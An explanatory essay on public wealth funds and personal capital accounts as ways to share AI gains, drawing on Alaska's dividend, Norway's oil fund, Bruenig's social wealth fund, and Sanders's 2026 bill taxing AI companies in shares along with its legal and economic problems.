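# Public wealth funds as a way to share the gains from AI

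## What a citizens' wealth fund is, and how Alaska and Norway run theirs

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of shares, bonds, property and other financial assets that a state owns and invests for a return. A citizens' wealth fund is a sovereign wealth fund run for the benefit of the state's whole population. Its returns may fund public services or a citizens' dividend, an equal cash payment to each eligible person. In *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018), the American policy analyst Matt Bruenig calls this a social wealth fund and proposes one for the United States. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill that would give a federal fund half the shares in the leading AI companies. Both men cite Alaska, which has paid a dividend since 1982. Bruenig also cites Norway, which has a far larger fund but pays no dividend.

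To the person who receives it, a citizens' dividend looks much like a basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. But a government can pay a basic income out of each year's taxes without owning any assets, whereas a dividend comes from the return on assets the public already holds. The size of the dividend therefore depends on how much the fund owns and how well its investments do. The dividend still has a cost, because the state could have spent the money it puts into the fund, or pays out of it, on something else.

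A state can also own shares in companies without having a wealth fund. In a 2026 essay for the People's Policy Project, the think tank he founded, Bruenig illustrates the difference with Norway. The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of the energy company Equinor, 53.97 percent of the telecommunications company Telenor and 34 percent of the bank DNB. Norway classes these as state-owned enterprises, in which the state keeps large stakes for strategic reasons. Its oil fund, by contrast, spreads its money widely and seeks a financial return. Bruenig admits that, by this standard, Sanders's plan would turn the AI companies into partial state-owned enterprises. He treats the point as a quibble, but it matters when using Alaska or Norway as a model for AI, because their funds hold small stakes in a wide range of investments, while the value of a fund that owned half of a few AI companies would depend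 on how those companies performed.

### Alaska

Oil from Alaska's North Slope brought the state large revenues in the 1970s, and legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). In 1976 Governor Jay Hammond got a constitutional amendment onto the ballot, and voters passed it by two to one. The amendment, as given in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and lease income into a permanent fund. (A royalty is what a company pays the owner of minerals to extract them.) Later statutes raised the share to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979. The state may invest the principal but may not spend it. Realized earnings go into a separate earnings reserve account,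 which the legislature can spend by a simple majority.

In 1980 Alaska's legislature voted to pay every adult a dividend of $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959. The U.S. Supreme Court struck that law down in 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, and lawmakers turned to equal payments. The first checks, for $1,000, went out on June 14 of that year. Children receive the same amount as adults.

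The original payout rule counted realized income, such as interest, rents, company dividends and profits from sales, but not paper gains. The statute in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) makes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years available for distribution. A companion section, also on Justia, sends half of that to the dividend. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, $4.2 billion would be available, $2.1 billion would go to dividends, and 625,000 recipients would get $3,360 each. Bruenig's 2018 account leaves out the halving, which makes the formula look twice as generous as it is.

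Adding up five years smooths the payment only partly. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that it jumped from $900 in 2013 to $1,884 in 2014, when the crash year that ended in June 2009 dropped out of the five-year total.

In 2016, after the oil money ran short, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the sum that legislators had approved for dividends. In *Hearing Request for House Bills 65 and 66*, state representative George Rauscher (2017) asked his colleagues to give each resident back the roughly $1,030 they had lost. After a legal challenge, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the governor and legislature could treat the dividend like any other item in the budget, even though the statute says the money "shall" go to the dividend. In *Permanent fund appropriation language*, Megan Wallace (2025), the legislature's chief counsel,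 advised senators that they may take any amount from the earnings reserve for any public purpose, whatever the statutes say.

In 2018, Alaska added a second payout rule. The Alaska Legislature's *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (2018) limits the total yearly draw, for dividends and public services together, to a percentage of the fund's average market value over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years. The rate was 5.25 percent at first and 5 percent from July 2021. The bill left the dividend formula unchanged, as Petroleum News noted when it passed, but lawmakers routinely disregard that formula. By Wallace's reasoning, the limit on the total draw is also only a statute, and the fund's managers want a constitutional amendment to secure it.

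The table sets each dividend beside the draw for the fiscal year in which the state paid it.

| Year | Payment per person | Total draw from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $3.36 billion |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $3.53 billion |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $3.66 billion |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3.80 billion |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $4.0 billion |

The draw climbed every year while the payment went up and down, so the fund's investment results cannot explain the swings. Budget negotiations can, because legislators have used them to set the amount since 2017, as the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains. Legislators also add to the payment when high oil prices raise state revenue. The 2024 payment included $298.17 of "energy relief", according to the Juneau Empire. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) counts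 $200 of energy relief in the $1,200. KSTK (2026), a local radio station, reported that this money came from high oil prices during the U.S.-Iran war. Without it the dividend was $1,000 for the second year running, and the Juneau Independent (2026) calls the 2025 payment the lowest ever after inflation.

Another explanation, from *Politicized?*, an article on the partisan news site Must Read Alaska, is that legislators pay more in election years. That fits 2022 and 2024 but not 2020, also an election year, when the dividend fell from $1,606 to $992. The same article puts the 2025 dividend under the old formula at about $3,900. Paying that to more than 600,000 people would have used over three-fifths of the year's draw, which now supplies two-thirds of the state's general revenue. The legislature paid $1,000 and kept most of the rest for public services.

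### What the dividend did to work and poverty

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so the state has no natural comparison group. Jones and Marinescu therefore built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen to make it resemble Alaska in employment, age, sex, schooling and industry from 1977 to 1981, before the dividend began. For employment, they used Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They compared the real and synthetic Alaska from 1982 to 2014, then ran 1,836 placebo comparisons with other states and starting years to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

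The share of people in work was essentially the same in Alaska as in its synthetic twin, at 0.1 percentage points higher. The share working part time was 1.8 points higher, a 17 percent increase over the earlier level, and only about 2 percent of the placebos showed a gap that large. Married women, whose part-time share was 3.5 points higher, seem to account for much of the increase.

Bruenig cites the employment result to answer the worry that people will stop working. It does answer the worry about mass withdrawal from work, but a smaller fall remains possible, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Studies of lottery winners imply that payments of this size should lower employment by about 1.7 points, which Jones and Marinescu cannot exclude. They suspect that this fall happened, but that Alaskans offset it by spending the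 dividend locally and so creating jobs. They calculate that this spending adds about one point to employment. As indirect support, they report that employment fell in industries that sell beyond the state and held steady in those that serve local customers. For those comparisons, though, synthetic Alaska matched the real one badly even before 1982.

The part-time result is less certain than it first appears. When the two economists used a single set of weights for both outcomes, employment rose by 3.2 points and the part-time effect was no longer statistically significant. When they compared Alaska with Washington State alone, the part-time effect nearly vanished. A 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced hours of work, but its design leaves out any jobs that the spending creates. The average household received about $3,900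 a year, so Alaska's experience doesn't show what a payment large enough to live on would do.

The main study of how the dividend affects poverty, which Rauscher attached to his bills, is *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016) by Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage. The Census Bureau's surveys have no question about the dividend and record no income for children under 15. Only about half of Alaskan households reported any income in the category where the dividend usually appears. To correct for this, Berman and Reamey removed anything that looked like a dividend from each person's reported income, then added the year's actual payment for everyone who had lived in Alaska a year earlier. They counted the people below the federal poverty line with and without that payment.

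From 2011 to 2015, the dividend lowered the poverty rate by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Without it, about 25 percent more people would have been poor. The university's summary, *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (Saport, 2017), leads with a bigger number, 25,000 people lifted out of poverty in 2015, when the dividend was $2,072, the highest up to then. An update, *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024), estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40 percent since 1990. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the rate dropped from 28 percent to under 22 percent. The effect has weakened since 2000 because the payment has not kept up with inflation.

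These figures compare the same incomes with and without the dividend, so they don't account for any effect of the dividend on earnings, or for what else the state might have done for poor families with the money. Jones and Marinescu looked for signs of that trade-off and found a possible drop in education spending, but they describe the data as suggestive at best.

Berman and Reamey write that legislators created the dividend to give residents a reason to insist on careful management of the fund. The principal has survived, and the whole fund was worth $89.3 billion on April 30, 2026. The dividend has done less well, even though 64 percent of residents in a survey that Bruenig reports preferred a state income tax to a smaller check.

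### Norway

Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's petroleum revenue in shares, bonds and real estate, all outside Norway. Investing abroad keeps oil money from pushing up prices and wages at home, and it means the fund doesn't give the government ownership of Norwegian businesses. The state does own plenty of Norwegian business through the enterprises described above and through a separate, much smaller fund for Norwegian and other Nordic companies. By Bruenig's figures, the global fund was worth 241 percent of Norway's yearly output at the end of 2016. Alaska's fund was worth about 113 percent of its state's output a year later. The Norwegian fund was worth roughly $2 trillion in 2026, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University.

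Norway's spending rule limits the government to spending, on average over time, the fund's expected real return, which is the return after inflation. Politicians set the expected return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. On $2 trillion, 3 percent is about $60 billion a year. If the forecast is right, the fund keeps its buying power indefinitely. Alaska's 5 percent limit follows the same logic but is based on a higher forecast.

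The Norwegian money goes into the state budget to pay for public spending, and individuals receive no payments. Bruenig calculates that if Norway had paid out everything its funds and state companies earned in a recent year, each resident would have received $25,500. Most of that was the global fund's 2017 return. No cautious payout rule would allow a payment that large, because it would have left nothing to cover inflation or a bad year.

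Alaska sends checks to individuals partly because an earlier benefit went unnoticed. As governor, Hammond gave Alaskans a $150 tax credit funded by higher gas taxes, but later found that almost nobody remembered it. He wanted "to put a check in everyone's hand" so that people would notice and defend the benefit.

### Is AI like oil?

Sanders rests his case for an AI fund on a comparison with these resource funds. The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate bill amount to this argument:

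- When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
- AI is a public resource, because it gets its economic value from humanity's books, songs, code, research and conversations.
- So the public should share in the wealth that AI generates.

Alaska illustrates the first premise, and the bill lists the state's dividends from 2022 to 2025. Critics dispute the second. The Hoover Institution essay objects that AI "is not a natural resource" and that its value depends on continued innovation by private firms. The objection is partly about ownership. Alaska and Norway had a claim to their oil before anyone drilled for it, and Alaska charged royalties as an owner would. The AI companies already have private owners, and Sanders would halve those owners' percentages by making the companies issue new shares to the government. The objection is also about incentives, because AI,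 unlike oil in the ground, exists only if people keep building it, and investors who expect to lose half their stake may put their money elsewhere.

Bruenig's essay for the People's Policy Project restates Sanders's reply that AI companies train their models on what everyone else wrote, and get a windfall unless they pay for it. On this view, the public is asking for something like a royalty. This answers one part of the objection quite well, since oil companies are also private and need skill and capital, yet nobody concludes that they should get the crude for free.

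The argument is weaker for the rest. Alaska held title to its oil, whereas the text and images in training data have millions of separate authors, many of whom hold copyrights. If the companies took their work without paying, as the bill alleges, the obvious remedy is to pay those authors, and sending every American an equal check is a strange way to do that. The bill also credits "humanity" with creating AI's value but reserves the payments for the American people. A royalty is a charge for one input, and the bill's findings don't explain why this input should be worth half the company. Alaska and Norway save their oil proceeds for later generations because a barrel can be sold only once, whereas training a model on a book doesn't use anything up.

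A proposed tax on salmon may be a better Alaskan precedent for an AI fund. In the 1960s, before he was governor, Hammond managed Bristol Bay Borough, where firms from Seattle took 97 percent of the catch and the town had no high school or sewers. He proposed a 3 percent tax on the fish, an investment account for the proceeds and a yearly dividend for residents. He needed only the power to tax and voters who thought that the people living beside the fishery should get something from it, not proof that the borough owned the salmon. Voters rejected the plan but later accepted the tax, without the dividend, in return for an end to the local property tax. The case for an AI fund can likewise be made without claiming that AI is a public resource. Bruenig's own 2018 plan takes this approach. He starts from the unequal ownership of wealth in general and would finance the fund largely through taxes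 on capital in every industry.

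## Bruenig's common fund and the personal accounts of universal basic capital

Bruenig proposed his American Solidarity Fund in August 2018, for reasons unrelated to AI. By his figures, the richest 1 percent of American families own more than the bottom 95 percent combined, and the bottom third own nothing. He thinks this gap reinforces itself, because wealth brings in income and people with more income save more of it. He wants the federal government to build up a large portfolio of shares, bonds and property and make every citizen over 17 an equal owner of it.

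Each adult would hold one share in Bruenig's fund. They could not sell it, and it would return to the fund when they died. The share would pay a yearly dividend, and they could follow its value on a website like those of private investment firms. Bruenig leaves out children, whom he would support through a separate allowance. He would prefer to leave out retired people too, since they have Social Security, but he doubts that such a large group of voters would accept exclusion.

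### Where the assets would come from

Bruenig lists five sources of assets: donations, property the government already owns, levies, borrowing and the central bank. He doubts that rich people would donate enough. Federal land, worth $1.8 trillion, could go into the fund, and government agencies could pay it rent for their buildings. But he expects substantial, continuing growth only from the other three.

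Bruenig suggests starting the fund with a one-time tax of 3 percent on the market value of listed companies. They were worth $32.1 trillion at the end of 2017, so the tax would raise $963 billion, which he rounds to $1 trillion. Companies could pay in cash or in new shares. A company worth $100 billion that chose shares would issue $3 billion of them to the fund, leaving its existing owners with 97 percent. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, $963 billion would give about 250 million adults roughly $150 each annually. He therefore adds permanent levies, including 0.5 percent a year on companies' market value, 5 percent on companies that go public, 3 percent on mergers and much higher inheritance taxes.

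He would also have the government borrow at low interest and buy shares. From 1990 to 2017, one-year Treasury bonds paid 3.17 percent on average, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 11.3 percent a year with dividends included. The gap is 8.13 percentage points. On $1 trillion of borrowed money that comes to about $81 billion a year, and 28 years of it add up to Bruenig's total of $2.275 trillion. (The debt stays at $1 trillion, because each year's loan replaces the last.)

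The sum is correct, but most of that gap is what investors earn for accepting the risk that shares will fall sharply. In 2008 the S&P 500 lost 37 percent, even counting dividends. A fund that began the year with $1 trillion of shares bought with borrowed money would have ended it with $630 billion, while owing the full $1 trillion and about $32 billion in interest. The loss of roughly $400 billion equals five years of average gains. If the fund had already paid out its gains as dividends, one of the uses Bruenig suggests, it would have had no reserve. The government would have had to cover the loss during a recession or keep borrowing and hope for a recovery. Shares did recover, and the $2.275 trillion already includes 2008, but nobody could have counted on a recovery at the time. Bruenig says a real fund would avoid borrowing when shares were especially expensive, but it would have to be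 able to tell when they were.

Accounting for market risk can turn an estimated federal saving into a cost. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* quotes two Congressional Budget Office estimates for the same federal loans and guarantees, issued in 2019. The standard method showed a saving of $37.4 billion. The fair-value method, which includes a charge for market risk, showed a cost of $37.9 billion. Bruenig's borrowing example has no such charge.

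His last source is the Federal Reserve, which creates money to buy Treasury bonds and could buy shares instead. The Bank of Japan has done this, and its holdings of shares and similar investments grew from 1.5 trillion yen in January 2008 to 21.1 trillion yen, or $193 billion, in May 2018.

In *SWF+UBD*, a September 2018 post on the blog Interfluidity, Steve Randy Waldman supports the fund but warns that buying with borrowed or newly created money may simply push up share prices. If all assets are worth $100, $20 should buy the fund a fifth of them. But if its purchases drive the total to $200, it gets only a tenth, and the existing owners are richer than before. He would rather tax money that rich people would otherwise invest, so that the fund's purchases replace theirs.

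### Payouts and votes

Each year the fund would pay out a fixed percentage of its average market value over five years. Bruenig would set the percentage to match the fund's long-run return after inflation. In his example, the fund's value rises by $1 trillion a year, from $8 trillion to $12 trillion. The average is $10 trillion, so a 4 percent payout would be $400 billion, or about $1,600 per adult.

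Averaging delays the effect of a crash but doesn't remove it. If the fund dropped from $12 trillion to $8 trillion in the sixth year, the average would still be $10 trillion, because the new value would replace the first year's $8 trillion. The payout would stay at $400 billion, or 5 percent of what the fund then held. If the fund stayed at $8 trillion, the payout would shrink to $320 billion over the next four years.

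A corporation owned by the Treasury would manage the fund, and its shares would carry votes on matters such as who sits on a company's board. Bruenig describes three ways to handle those votes:

- The fund abstains, as the economist Dean Baker prefers.
- The fund follows Treasury guidelines, for example on chief executives' pay.
- Citizens vote online or hand their votes to an organization they trust, such as a union federation or an environmental group.

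Bruenig favors Treasury guidelines, at least at first. He calls abstention a serious mistake because it would leave control with the richest shareholders, and he sees no reason to think they would vote better than an elected government. The economist Roger Farmer, quoted in Phenomenal World's *Wealth Begets Wealth*, also wants the government to borrow and buy shares, but without votes, because he rejects "political control of corporate agendas". The choice would matter even for a fairly small fund. Waldman estimates that one with 6 or 7 percent of the country's assets might own 10 to 20 percent of the biggest companies, enough for considerable influence.

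### The Swedish precedent

Bruenig's option of paying tax in shares has a precedent in Sweden. In a 1978 book, the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that companies pay 20 percent of their profits in new shares to "wage-earner funds" run by the unions. He calculated that with profits of 15 percent, the funds would own a majority of the shares after 25 years. His result holds if the 15 percent is measured against a company's value. The number of shares would then grow by a fifth of 15 percent, or 3 percent, a year, and after 25 years the original owners would hold 1/1.03²⁵, or 48 percent.

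The Social Democrats adopted the plan and won the 1982 election, but the version they introduced in 1984 was much weaker. Companies paid a small cash tax on excess profits, and regional funds used the money to buy shares. By 1991 the funds owned 7 percent of Swedish company stock. A conservative government elected that year halted the program.

Bruenig thinks the left should stop mourning this defeat, since Norway's public bodies now own more than a third of the Oslo stock market. But Norway didn't acquire that stake by making companies hand over new shares. Bruenig's levies look more like Meidner's plan, and the next government could stop them just as easily.

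### The objections

The People's Policy Project's *Response to Andy Kessler on the Social Wealth Fund* (2018) quotes the columnist Andy Kessler calling the plan a "trapdoor" to socialism. Bruenig is a socialist and says he wants society, rather than millionaires, to own capital, so the two disagree mainly about whether that would be bad.

Mike Konczal of the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute shared many of Bruenig's aims but opposed the fund. In The Intercept's *A “Social Wealth Fund” Could be the Next Big Idea*, he argued that it might lead people to believe that government must save before it can spend, and that it would miss privately held firms such as Koch Industries, which a higher corporate income tax would reach. Bruenig partly allows for the second objection by suggesting that his tax on market value might cover unlisted companies. On saving, Bruenig replied in the People's Policy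 Project's *A Response to Mike Konczal on the Social Wealth Fund* (2018) that the fund would never spend its principal and that its purpose is to change who owns capital.

Konczal's deeper worry was that citizens who receive dividends would start to think like shareholders and support whatever raises profits, including weaker environmental rules. Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, objects on the same grounds to putting OpenAI and Anthropic stock into a public fund, which he says would create an "investor mentality". Bruenig answers that "shareholders" would then mean everyone, and that ending the conflict between wages and profits is the point of socialism.

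That is a reasonable answer for a fund that owns nearly everything, but such a fund would take decades to build. If the fund owned 7 percent of companies, the public would get back at most seven cents of each dollar that moved from wages to profits. People could easily welcome a rising stock market that was making them worse off. Waldman sees this danger too. He thinks the fund's shareholder votes might offset it by making companies behave better, but he calls the balance "anybody's guess".

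In These Times is more hopeful, arguing that citizens who can't cash in their share have no reason to vote for short-term gains. But a 75-year-old whose share disappears at death has a reason to want higher payouts now.

The payments would also be small for a long time. Hillary Clinton considered a national version of Alaska's dividend for her 2016 campaign but dropped it because her team couldn't make the numbers work. Waldman shows why. Paying 250 million adults $12,000 a year would cost $3 trillion annually. At a 4 percent payout, that would require a $75 trillion fund, about 80 percent of the country's net worth in 2018. A $1,200 payment, about the size of Alaska's, would require a $7.5 trillion fund.

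He still backs the idea, because a fund's returns compound without a new vote in Congress. In his simulation, a tax raises $1 trillion in its first year and grows by 5 percent a year, while the fund earns 8 percent a year and pays out 4 percent. After about 15 years, the fund earns more each year than the tax raises.

### Accounts instead of a fund

Universal basic capital is the idea that everyone should own income-producing assets, often in a personal account. Writers use the term loosely. In *A Springboard for New Citizens*, for example, Le Grand means a grant of capital to every citizen. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, reports on a California proposal of the same name, in which adults would own shares in one state fund, much as in Bruenig's plan.

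The institute's founder, Nicolas Berggruen, and his colleague Nathan Gardels want personal accounts within a larger fund. Their *Universal Basic Capital* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality rises when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. They argue that if AI shifts income from workers to owners, a basic income only moves some of the money afterwards, whereas spreading ownership changes who receives it to begin with. They call this "pre-distribution". The difference from a basic income is smaller than it sounds, because someone has to pay for the assets. Half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, Berggruen and Gardels note, so accounts that rely on people's own contributions would miss those who need them most. One source of public money they discuss is a 1 percent tax on certain data-based revenue in California, which would have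 raised $434 million on 2021 figures, or about $11 per Californian.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a far bigger transfer through an American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021). Each year, the fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of private land, payable in cash. It would then distribute the shares and cash to every citizen over 18, so it would mostly pass assets along rather than keep them, as Bruenig's fund would.

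Altman estimated that a 2.5 percent annual tax on American companies and land would give each adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. He assumed that the companies, then worth $50 trillion, and the land, then worth $30 trillion, would double in value but lose 15 percent because of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5 percent of it is $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. The 15 percent looks too low. If shares pay out 3.5 percent of their price each year and the tax takes 2.5 percent, investors who want the same return as before will buy only when the payout reaches 6 percent of the price. Other things being equal, the price would have to fall by about 40 percent.

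The United States already has a modest version of personal accounts. A July 2025 law created "Trump accounts", which are retirement accounts for children. The government gives $1,000 to citizens born from 2025 through 2028 whose parents sign up, according to PLANADVISER's *IRS, Treasury Explain How to Open Trump Accounts*. Berggruen and Gardels incorrectly write that every child under eight gets the money. Families and employers can add a combined $5,000 a year, according to an IRS notice. The billionaires Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $250 for each of 25 million children who are too old for the $1,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines details for Trump accounts*.

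Until the year a child turns 18, the money in a Trump Account must stay in low-cost funds that track a broad index of mainly American companies. The law excludes single-industry indexes, as the IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) confirms. From the year the child turns 18, ordinary retirement-account rules generally apply, so the owner can withdraw money but usually pays tax on it, and often a penalty before age 59½.

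In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed making these accounts permanent and extending them to young adults starting work and people in jobs exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults (Anthropic 2026). Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving, and AI company shares could help fund the accounts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic complains that existing accounts can hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". That isn't quite right, since the S&P 500 includes Alphabet and Microsoft, but a fund made up only of AI companies would need a change in the law. Anthropic gives no amount per person and admits that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for jobs lost soon. At 6 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,800 after a decade.

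### How the two approaches differ

| Plan | Can people sell? | Who votes the company shares? |
|---|---|---|
| American Solidarity Fund | No | The fund, under Treasury guidelines at first |
| American Equity Fund | Yes, but they can't sell or pledge future payments | Each holder, if the shares carry votes |
| Trump accounts | After childhood, under retirement-account rules | The managers of the index funds |
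| Anthropic's accounts | Yes, for retraining, moving and similar costs | Not specified |

The right to sell makes an account useful in an emergency or for starting a business, but the people with the least money are likely to sell first and stop being owners. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the choice of whether to allow sales to the choice between food stamps and cash. People left to themselves may save too little or invest badly, but they also know their own needs.

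Trammell and Ho prefer personal capital to a state fund for voting, because its owners can vote without going through the government. But Trump accounts hold index funds, whose managers cast the votes, so their owners have less say than they would with Bruenig's online ballot. Trammell and Ho also see a case for pooling money, since some private companies accept only large investors.

A crash would cut everyone's dividend from Bruenig's fund by the same amount, spread over several years. With a personal account, the loss depends on when the owner needs the money. Someone who lost a job at the end of 2008 and sold an S&P 500 fund got 37 percent less than they would have a year earlier. AI shares might protect workers better if AI took their jobs, because share prices could then be high, but in an ordinary recession they would probably fall with the rest of the market.

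Ownership in Bruenig's fund stays equal, since nobody can buy or inherit a second share. Balances in Trump accounts diverge from the start. At 6 percent a year, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,900 in 18 years, but a child whose family also adds $5,000 every year ends up with about $157,000. Altman's plan would limit such gaps by giving everyone the same number of new shares each year, regardless of what they had done with earlier ones.

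Personal accounts may be harder for a later government to undo than a common fund. Britain's Child Trust Fund opened savings accounts for children from 2003 until a new government ended the program in 2011. The children kept their accounts, and Berggruen and Gardels report that these were worth £9 billion in April 2023, of which the state had put in £2 billion.

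## How the public would get AI companies' shares, and who would vote them

In 2026 American politicians and companies discussed two ways of getting shares in AI companies for a common fund or personal accounts. Sanders's bill would make the companies issue shares as a tax. OpenAI has discussed giving up some shares voluntarily, provided its rivals do the same.

### Sanders's tax

The bill grew out of *Sharing the Algorithm*, an academic article by the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares, to compensate the public for the data and jobs it loses to AI and to give it a voice in how the companies behave. Bearer-Friend said that three Senate offices contacted him within a week of his posting the manuscript in October 2025 (GW Today, *Ask a GW Expert*, 2026). The two professors set no tax rate but wrote that they did not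 envision a controlling stake, while Sanders chose 50 percent.

Fortune (2026) described his plan as a one-time tax on the largest AI firms. The text of the U.S. Senate bill is broader on both counts. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, whether or not it makes a profit. Four kinds of business count:

- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations
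- AI data centers
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI
- robots that use AI to work partly or wholly without direct human control

A tractor maker with $200 million in sales of self-driving machines would probably qualify. A large liquid-cooled data center could qualify even if it ran no AI. This broad definition helps explain why Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware, while Bruenig estimates just over $1 trillion in his People's Policy Project essay. His estimate includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business.

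Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and the tax would then fall only on the new AI company. Google, for example, would have to split off Gemini. The new company could not own shares in a non-AI business, lend to one or share directors with one, and a non-AI business could not own shares in the AI company. Under a strict reading, Microsoft's software business could not keep its stake in OpenAI.

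The split solves a problem that Bearer-Friend and Polcz had identified. Taxing all of Google would also give the public a share of its advertising business. Taxing only an AI subsidiary would avoid that, but Google could manipulate the subsidiary's value if no outside shareholders were monitoring it. After a full split, Google's present shareholders would presumably own the AI company directly and could monitor it themselves. But ninety days is very little time to break up a company of that size, and the tax would be due at the deadline even if the split were unfinished.

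Under the initial tax, a company with 100 shares issues 100 new ones to the fund. The existing owners keep their shares but now own half the company. If the company has several classes of shares, the fund gets half of each, including any founders' shares with extra votes. A founder with 52 percent of the votes would therefore be left with 26 percent.

After that, whenever the company issued shares to anyone else, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

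| Step | Private owners' shares | Fund's shares | Fund's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the initial tax | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Company sells 20 shares | 120 | 100 | 45.5 |
| Company issues 20 more to the fund | 120 | 120 | 50 |

The tax isn't strictly "one-time". The matching rule also covers shares that employees receive as pay, even those from stock options that predate the law.

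The rule would make raising money by selling shares expensive. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax, with $50 billion belonging to the fund and $50 billion to private owners. It then raises $10 billion from new investors, who expect shares worth what they paid. If the company is now worth $110 billion, the fund's half is $55 billion and the new investors have $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion. They would break even only if the $10 billion investment added $20 billion to the company's value. Borrowing doesn't trigger the rule, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and debt makes a company more likely to go bankrupt in a downturn.

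Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their own version would reduce investment in AI, but they think the industry's profits would still attract investors. They have in mind a smaller stake, and they want a single payment with no further taxes because even a low tax, repeated every year, could eventually give the government control.

Several provisions are meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax. Businesses that buy large amounts of AI equipment or services would have to report their suppliers. The penalty for underpaying would be calculated as though the fund were entitled to 60 percent. An AI company that merged into a foreign one would usually still count as American if its former shareholders held most of the new company, or if its managers mainly ran it from the United States and it did substantial business there.

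Sanders released the bill's text on June 18 (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

### Can the government collect a tax in shares?

The main precedent for a tax paid in company shares is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that businesses paid in oyster shells. The state used the shells to rebuild the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that the Court considered shells "ordinary articles of commerce" and argue that the same reasoning applies to shares. They also cite a payment in shares that was not a tax. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people who had sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI a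 23 percent stake in it.

The professors expect companies to argue that the tax is really a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires fair payment. One legal test is whether the government demands something interchangeable, like money, or a specific asset. Investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but the professors acknowledge that no tax case has addressed the question. They also argue that the government would confiscate nothing, since the owners would keep their existing shares. That distinction is weak, because each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

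Companies could also argue that the levy is a "direct tax". The Constitution requires the federal government to divide such taxes among the states in proportion to their populations, which would be practically impossible for a tax on AI companies clustered in a few places. The bill calls the levy an excise, a tax on an activity, and excises are exempt from that requirement. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that their tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect, and a property tax is much closer to a direct tax. The oyster case doesn't answer this objection because it involved a state tax, and the requirement applies only to federal taxes.

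### OpenAI's offer

Altman was discussing public ownership before Sanders announced his bill. According to Semafor, he offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025 and had in mind a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump accounts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund could pay its returns to citizens and "invest in diversified, long-term assets", which would make its portfolio more like Norway's than the Sanders fund's.

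OpenAI wrote only that government and the AI industry should decide jointly where the fund's first assets would come from, though Semafor describes the proposal as a fund of donated shares. OpenAI did not specify the fund's size, any contribution of its own or rules for who would run the fund. In August it awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop its policy ideas (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

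Altman told Sanders at a meeting in June that he supported public ownership but not at 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump told reporters the same week that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing". The stakes then under discussion ranged from 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

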